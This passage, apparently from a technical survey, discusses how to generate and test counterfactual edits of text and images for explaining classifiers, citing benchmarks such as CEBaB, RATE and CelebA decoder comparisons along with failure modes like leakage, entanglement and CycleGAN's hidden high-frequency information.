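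Toker and colleagues conclude that methods score well on CEBaB by imitating human editors. People and language models both make the smallest edit that changes the concept, so their edited texts are similar whether or not the edit shows the concept's true effect. The best rewriter on CEBaB was the small model trained on human edits, which fits this view.

A second explanation is that Gemini had to guess the equations. It could not tell from an interview that, in this invented world, a male psychiatric nurse would have worked in intensive care as a woman. Such an error comes from not knowing $M$, and is weak evidence of how well Gemini could serve as $\alpha$ if given the updated concepts. In a smaller test on personal statements, a prompt that fixed all other concepts had an error of 0.54. The prompt used for the main results let downstream concepts vary and had an error of 0.57, although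 Toker and colleagues call it the best. Gemini's guesses about downstream concepts may therefore have added more error than they removed. The matching methods also averaged over three texts, which had helped every method on CEBaB.

### Side effects of the rewriter

When a language model edits a text to change one concept, it may also change others that were correlated with it in the model's training data. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (2025), texts that Llama 3 8B had edited to be "humorous" were more offensive than the control texts in 99 percent of comparisons. If $h$ responded to the offensiveness, the explanation would wrongly attribute that response to the humour.

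Rewording a text can change a model's output even when the meaning stays the same. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports that changing only the patient's gender in medical exam questions changed 14.9 percent of a language model's answers. This is not clear evidence of gender bias, because only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant after comparison with the effect of rewording that preserves the meaning, and chance alone would produce about six at a 5 percent threshold. The same procedure found a clear gender bias in the classification of biographies by occupation, so it can detect real effects.

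The problem also affects LIBERTy's reference texts. GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch, so greetings and small talk may change along with the concept. The reference effect includes any difference these extra changes make to $h$'s output.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose rewriting a text twice, because a single rewrite can change more than the intended concept. They study reward models, which score the quality of a text, and noticed that GPT-4o corrects typing errors without being asked. In one test, the concept was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should hardly affect its score. They added typing errors only to the reviews that start with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. After GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it scored −5.6, as if the vowel had lowered the score by two points. But when GPT-4o rewrote the new version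 to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, which suggests that the first rewrite raised the score by correcting the typing errors.

For a text that has the concept, they therefore compare the two rewrites with each other and leave out the original:

$$h\big(\alpha(1,\, \alpha(0, x))\big) - h\big(\alpha(0, x)\big)$$

Both texts have gone through the rewriter, so its corrections of typing errors cancel out. As the researchers added more typing errors, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. The method costs only about $60 for 25,000 reviews.

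The proof that it works on average assumes that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the edit and that their influence on $h$ simply adds to that of the concept. Corrected typing errors plausibly satisfy the first assumption. Offensive jokes probably don't, because a rewriter that adds them to make a text funny may delete them to make it serious. Reber and colleagues estimate averages, so their result does not show that any single rewrite is the right counterfactual.

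Newer systems try to prevent side effects. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) prompts a model to change only one concept and then check for contradictions. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) requires the editor to keep even awkward phrasing and lets it declare an edit infeasible. Claude Sonnet judges each rewrite, Claude Opus gets one chance to correct a failure, and the system discards rewrites that fail again. These checks should catch obvious mistakes, but a judge that shares the editor's associations could miss the same side effects. Discarding failures also limits the explanations to texts that are easy to edit.

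### Recovering a text from its activations

A recent mathematical result seems to offer an exact inverse for text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that standard language models with randomly chosen starting weights almost surely give different activations for different prompts, and that ordinary training preserves this property. They found no two different prompts with the same activations in billions of comparisons on six models.

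Their algorithm also recovers the exact text from the activations at one layer. It tries tokens from the model's vocabulary in the first position until one reproduces the first activation, keeps that token, and moves to the second position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly describes the task as having one correct answer that is difficult to compute efficiently.

But this inverse maps activations to tokens, which anyone explaining an output already has. It supplies neither the encoder $\alpha^{-1}$ nor the decoder $\alpha$, because it doesn't involve concepts. Activations can identify a text uniquely without providing a way to change one concept in it and keep the rest the same.

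We also can't edit the activations and then recover the changed text, because edited activations may match no input. A match is especially unlikely for text, because there are only finitely many texts up to a given length, while activations can vary continuously. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) tested this by shifting a model's activations along a vector and then searching for a prompt that produces the same activations. Its experiments, which include the algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, indicate that no such prompt exists.

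## Testing a decoder and how it fails

Nobody can photograph the same man at the same moment with gray hair, so we usually have no true counterfactual to compare a decoder's output with. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, propose three tests that don't need one. Let $w(x)$ be the residual that the encoder finds in $x$, $x' = \alpha(z', w(x))$ the edited input, $d$ a distance between inputs, and $c_k$ a classifier that detects concept $k$. The tests are

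$$\text{composition} = d\big(x,\; \alpha(z, w(x))\big)$$

$$\text{reversibility} = d\big(x,\; \alpha(z, w(x'))\big)$$

$$\text{effectiveness}_k = d_k\big(c_k(x'),\; z'_k\big)$$

Composition measures how much an input changes when we encode and decode it without an edit. Reversibility measures how much the input differs from the original after we change a concept, encode the result, and change the concept back. Effectiveness measures whether the edited input shows the requested concept value. All three can be expressed as distances, where 0 is perfect, but researchers usually report effectiveness as an accuracy or F1 score, where higher is better.

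A useless decoder can pass two of the tests. Suppose an editor for the coloured bars returns every picture unchanged. Its composition and reversibility errors are both 0, but if we ask for a blue bar, the bar stays red. On handwritten digits in random colours, Monteiro and colleagues found that copying the input gave perfect scores for composition and reversibility, but a classifier detected the requested digit in only 10.5 percent of the outputs, about the rate expected by chance. A decoder that ignored the original picture produced the requested digit 97 percent of the time, but its composition error was 19.0, compared with 6.0 for the same decoder with its encoder. Even with the encoder, the error rose to 17.4 after ten rounds of encoding and decoding, by which point little of the original digit was left.

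*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) therefore warns against naming a best model unless it wins on all three tests. Even a decoder that passes all three perfectly may be wrong, since $\alpha_{\text{shift}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{flip}}$ both do. The three properties hold in every structural causal model and together characterise counterfactuals completely, so such a decoder behaves like some causal model, but not necessarily the right one.

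### Benchmarks from 2024 to 2026

*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad comparison. It tested a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), a hierarchical one (HVAE) and an adversarial decoder (GAN) on handwritten digits, small CelebA portraits and brain scans. The HVAE did best in most comparisons. On portraits, its composition error was 0.122, against 0.282 for the VAE and 0.276 for the GAN. These errors are LPIPS distances, which compare two pictures using the features of an image network and are 0 for identical pictures. The VAE blurred the faces, while the GAN kept them sharp but altered facial features and the background. All three did poorly on beards, with a best F1 score of 0.44.

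Diffusion decoders have since achieved lower composition error than the HVAE. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) leaves the image generator Stable Diffusion unchanged and trains an add-on that supplies the concepts. On the same portraits, it reduced the composition error to 0.017. It was also more effective than the HVAE for gender and beards, but slightly less effective for age and baldness. On larger portraits, it added or removed glasses about as reliably as the diffusion system of Rasal and colleagues (F1 scores of 0.99 and 0.97), and its reversibility error was 0.049, compared with 0.185 for their system.

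In November 2026, *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* compared these decoders with two ways of using Stable Diffusion 3 without training on CelebA. The first, inversion, uses a noise map as the residual, like the diffusion decoders described earlier. The second, FlowEdit, moves the picture directly by the difference between the generator's predictions for the new and old concepts, without computing a residual. The table gives F1 scores for four edits, and the LPIPS distance between the original picture and the one with the age changed.

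| Decoder | Age | Gender | Beard | Baldness | Distance (age edit) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copying the input | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | effectiveness |
| VAE | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.283 | composition |
| HVAE | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.026 | effectiveness |
| GAN | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.256 | composition |
| Stable Diffusion with the add-on | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.166 | no single test |
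| Stable Diffusion 3, inversion | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.369 | likeness to the original |
| Stable Diffusion 3, FlowEdit | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.078 | effectiveness for rare concepts |

In the first row, leaving the picture unedited gives a gender score of 0.35, which might otherwise sound like partial success. The HVAE often changed the contrast of the picture instead of the concept. Its score for age was 0.25 here but 0.65 in the 2024 benchmark, although both studies used CelebA and the same four concepts. Differences in training or in the classifier that judges the result can evidently matter as much as the type of decoder.

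Like composition, realism scores can be good even when an edit changes nothing, because an unchanged photograph is already realistic. The usual score, FID, compares a group of generated pictures with a group of real ones, and lower is better. FlowEdit got its best FID, 3.5, for baldness, the edit that hardly ever worked.

The researchers edited brain scans to enlarge the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the middle of the brain. Inversion achieved 82 percent of the requested change and FlowEdit 47 percent, but inversion produced unstable pictures in 15 of 273 cases and FlowEdit in none. The methods differed most in reversibility. After the ventricles were enlarged and then restored, the scan's distance from the original was 0.047 with FlowEdit and 0.435 with inversion. Inversion's typical edit had moved the scan by only 0.149, so undoing the edit left the scan farther from the original.

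The study also describes a failure that didn't show up in its scores. One model, trained from scratch on CelebA, produced a similar face for many requests, regardless of who was in the original. The faces showed the requested concept, and their distances from the originals looked normal. Comparing the edited pictures with each other can reveal this failure. If edits of different people look much more alike than the originals did, the decoder has lost the residual.

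### Information hidden in the picture

Some edits shouldn't be reversible. A picture of a bald man shouldn't contain information about the hairstyle he would otherwise have had. If a decoder makes a man bald and then restores his exact curls from the edited picture, it must have stored information about them in that picture. Melistas and colleagues left reversibility out of their benchmark because not every edit can be undone.

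*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports an example of this. CycleGAN translates pictures between two collections, here about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. It is trained to recover the original photograph after translating it into a map and back. A map leaves out most of a photograph's detail, such as roof colour, so the round trip should lose it. Yet one recovered photograph exactly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof that the map showed as plain gray.

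When the researchers increased the contrast of the map, faint variations appeared in areas that had looked empty. They then added random noise to the map before translating it back. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, which people can't see, damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG file, which discards some fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, which varies slowly across the picture, did little harm. CycleGAN had therefore stored most of the photograph in faint high-frequency patterns. The researchers could also make the network produce almost any photograph by adding such a pattern to an unrelated map.

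An explanation can go wrong because $h$ receives the same pixels. An edited portrait may show gray hair but also contain a faint copy of the dark hair. If $h$ responds to the copy, its output may stay at "young", which would lead to the wrong conclusion that hair colour has no effect. The copy could also work like an adversarial example and change the output when the visible edit would not. Both errors are plausible because the Fourier experiments on small photographs showed that ordinary image classifiers can be sensitive to high frequencies. StarGAN, the editor in the CelebA study, is trained with the same kind of round-trip penalty as CycleGAN, but Chu and colleagues did not test StarGAN.

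One can check for such patterns by slightly compressing the edited picture, or adding weak noise, and running $h$ again. If many outputs change back to what they were before the edit, the explanation depends on something invisible. This check works only if the same compression or noise leaves $h$'s outputs for real photographs mostly unchanged. Otherwise, it only shows that $h$ is fragile.

Preventing the patterns is harder. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) describes attempts to train a face editor by altering its pictures before converting them back. Mirroring, shifting and recolouring the pictures did not help, because the network still learned to hide the information. Adding noise helped somewhat but lost fine detail. Chu and colleagues suggest giving the network a separate channel for whatever the map can't show, so that it doesn't have to hide that information in the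 map. The residual $w$ is such a channel if we store it rather than recover it from the edited picture.

### The no-change baseline

Every decoded picture differs from the original in unintended ways, so we need to know how often decoding alone changes the output of $h$. Suppose that $h$ classifies 1,000 portraits as young. We encode and decode them without any edit, and $h$ now classifies 60 of the copies as old. We then decode them again with glasses added, and $h$ classifies 70 as old. Adding glasses raises the share of "old" outputs by only one percentage point, so it would be misleading to report that glasses change the output in 7 percent of cases.

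The two totals don't show what happened to individual portraits. If the 60 fragile portraits are all among the 70, glasses changed the output for only 10 portraits. If the two groups don't overlap at all, glasses turned 70 outputs to "old" and another 60 back to "young", so they changed 130 outputs and the effects nearly cancelled. In that case, a gap of 10 would be well within chance. A better test compares each edited picture with its own unedited copy, as Dash and colleagues do, and sets aside the 60 portraits whose copies already get a different output. Of the remaining 940, between 10 and 70 change when glasses are added, which is 1.1 to 7.4 percent.

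The baseline must use the same settings as the edit, including the strength of any guidance. It is useless for some decoders, such as FlowEdit, whose two predictions cancel when the old and new concepts are the same. FlowEdit then returns the original exactly, so the baseline is 0 percent however much damage a real edit does. A better comparison for these decoders is an edit that should not matter, such as changing a concept that $h$ is known to ignore, or adding glasses and removing them again.

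### Leakage

Leakage into the residual happens when $w$ still contains the old concept. The decoder can then rebuild the picture from $w$ alone, so training does little to make it use $z$. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) explains that an HVAE can fit the data well while ignoring its concept labels. Melistas and colleagues had this problem on CelebA and had to train their HVAE further against concept classifiers before its output changed with the labels.

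The typical symptom is excellent composition with poor effectiveness. Monteiro and colleagues measured this trade-off with an HVAE that stores the residual in 42 groups of numbers. When they kept all 42 groups from the original portrait, the composition error was 3.7 and the F1 score for changing smiles as requested was 0.85. When they kept only 8 and drew the rest at random, the F1 score rose to 0.93 but the composition error to 20.9.

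A direct test for leakage is to decode portraits of people with and without glasses, all with glasses set to 0, and train a new classifier to predict who wore glasses in the original. If the concepts are independent of the residual and the edit removes every trace of the glasses, the classifier will do no better than chance. If it does better, at least one of these assumptions is false. The classifier may pick up patterns that people can't see, so this test can be more sensitive than looking at the pictures.

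Keeping less of the residual or penalizing the information in it more heavily reduces leakage, but also makes the edited person less like the original.

### Entangled concepts

Two concepts become entangled when they occur together in the training data and nothing teaches the decoder to separate them. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that an earlier explanation method sometimes painted dark patches on women's chins when it aged their faces, apparently because age and beards are correlated among the men in CelebA. In *Causal-Adapter*, the simplest version of the add-on gave women male facial features when the only requested change was a beard.

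Medical images have less obvious examples. When Xia and colleagues used a diffusion decoder to change breast density in mammograms, strong guidance also made circular markers placed on the skin more visible. If a classifier relied on these markers, its output might change, and a doctor reading the explanation would wrongly attribute the change to density.

The usual test is to run a classifier for every listed concept on the edited pictures. Only the edited concept and those downstream of it in $M$ should change. This test can't detect a change that has no name in the vocabulary, such as dark patches that don't quite form a beard. A second test, which follows from composition, is to make the same edits in a different order. Adding glasses and then a smile should give the same picture as adding the smile first. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest also comparing a sequence of edits with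 a single edit that makes all the changes at once.

An extra training term can separate the concepts by keeping their internal codes distinct. With this term, the add-on drew women who had beards but otherwise female faces. Limiting each edit to the concept's part of the picture preserved more of the person, but it lowered the F1 score for baldness from 0.59 to 0.51.

### Rare combinations and unfamiliar pictures

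A decoder also fails when it was trained on too few examples of the requested combination. Monteiro and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had its own typical colour, trained a VAE on them, and then tried to change the digit without changing the colour. The colour was off by an average of 10.4 percent of the colour range. When they gave random colours to 1 percent of the training digits, the error fell to 2.7 percent, close to the 1.3 percent they got when all colours were random.

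They also tried resampling, which shows rare combinations more often during training. With the 1 percent of random colours, this reduced the error further, to 2.2 percent. Without the random colours, it reduced the error only from 10.4 to 6.4 percent, because resampling can't add combinations that are missing from the training data. An average over the whole test set can hide such failures, so effectiveness should be reported for each combination, along with the number of real examples it is based on.

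A generated picture can show the right concept and still be unlike anything in the data on which $h$ was trained. The output of $h$ on such a picture is weak evidence of its output for real people with gray hair. Two warning signs are that $h$ is less accurate on rebuilt copies than on the originals, and that its outputs for generated faces with gray hair are very different from its outputs for the few similar real ones.

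FID scores pictures only as a group, so it can't show whether a single explanation relies on unrealistic pictures. Retraining $h$ on decoded pictures would add them to its training distribution, but the explanation would then be about a different network. The remaining options are to improve the decoder or to withhold explanations for changes that have no real examples nearby.

### Why a concept classifier is a weak judge

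Effectiveness depends on the classifier $c_k$, which is usually trained on the same photographs as the decoder and $h$. If all three have learned to treat gray hair as a sign of age, the decoder will turn the hair gray when the age concept is increased, the classifier will classify the face as older, and none of the tests will detect the error.

Monteiro and colleagues measured how much such bias lowers the accuracy of the classifier used to test decoders. A classifier trained on digits in random colours recognised 99.2 percent of test digits. When 99 percent of the training digits had typical colours, it recognised only 90.7 percent, and resampling raised this to 96.7 percent. The ranking of the decoders hardly changed, which is reassuring for benchmarks, but an explanation depends on whether a given decoder is good enough, not on whether it beats another one.

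The classifier is an even weaker test if the decoder was trained to score well on it or on a similar one, because the decoder can learn to produce the features the classifier detects without producing the concept. The HVAE in the 2024 benchmark got much of its effectiveness from this extra training, and *Causal-Adapter* attributes visible artefacts in the HVAE's images to it.

Using separate data for the judge, the decoder and $h$ helps unless the datasets share a bias, as two collections of celebrity portraits probably do. A balanced test set, in which age and hair colour are unrelated, is better if there are enough pictures. One can also train a second decoder on different data and check whether the explanations stay the same.

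### What people and simulators add

People notice side effects that nobody thought to list, such as the patches on the chin. The CelebA study relied on the researchers' own inspection. A stricter check would show the original and the edited picture to people who don't know what the edit was, and ask them to name everything that changed. They should also see some unedited copies, to measure how many changes they report when there was no edit. But people can't see a pattern of three brightness levels, so the compression test is still needed. They also can't tell whether the edited picture shows how this particular man would have looked.

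A simulator can draw the same scene again with one property changed. The pendulum pictures, in which a lamp casts a pendulum's shadow, obey a known physical law. *Causal-Adapter* used them to separate errors in the causal model $M$ from errors in the decoder. When the lamp moved, the average error in the length of the shadow was 0.235 without a causal model, 0.104 with a wrong arrow in the graph and 0.051 with the right graph. With the true concept values in place of those computed by $M$, the error was 0.036, so most of the 0.051 came from the decoder or from the network that measures the shadow.

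On the same pictures, the error rose to 0.489 when the researchers set the shadow's length directly without moving the lamp or pendulum. An older diffusion decoder did about as badly, with an error of 0.492. Neither the decoders nor the measuring network was trained on pictures with shadows that the lamp could not cast.

A decoder can also do well on simulated data without using the original input. Monteiro and colleagues used 480,000 computer-drawn scenes covering every combination of six properties, such as the shape of an object and the colour of the wall. Their VAE changed each property without disturbing the others, and its composition error was the same after ten rounds as after one. But the six properties determine the whole picture, so the decoder could have ignored the original and drawn the scene from the list of properties. A simulator tests the residual only if researchers leave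 some properties off the list of concepts and check that the decoder preserves them.
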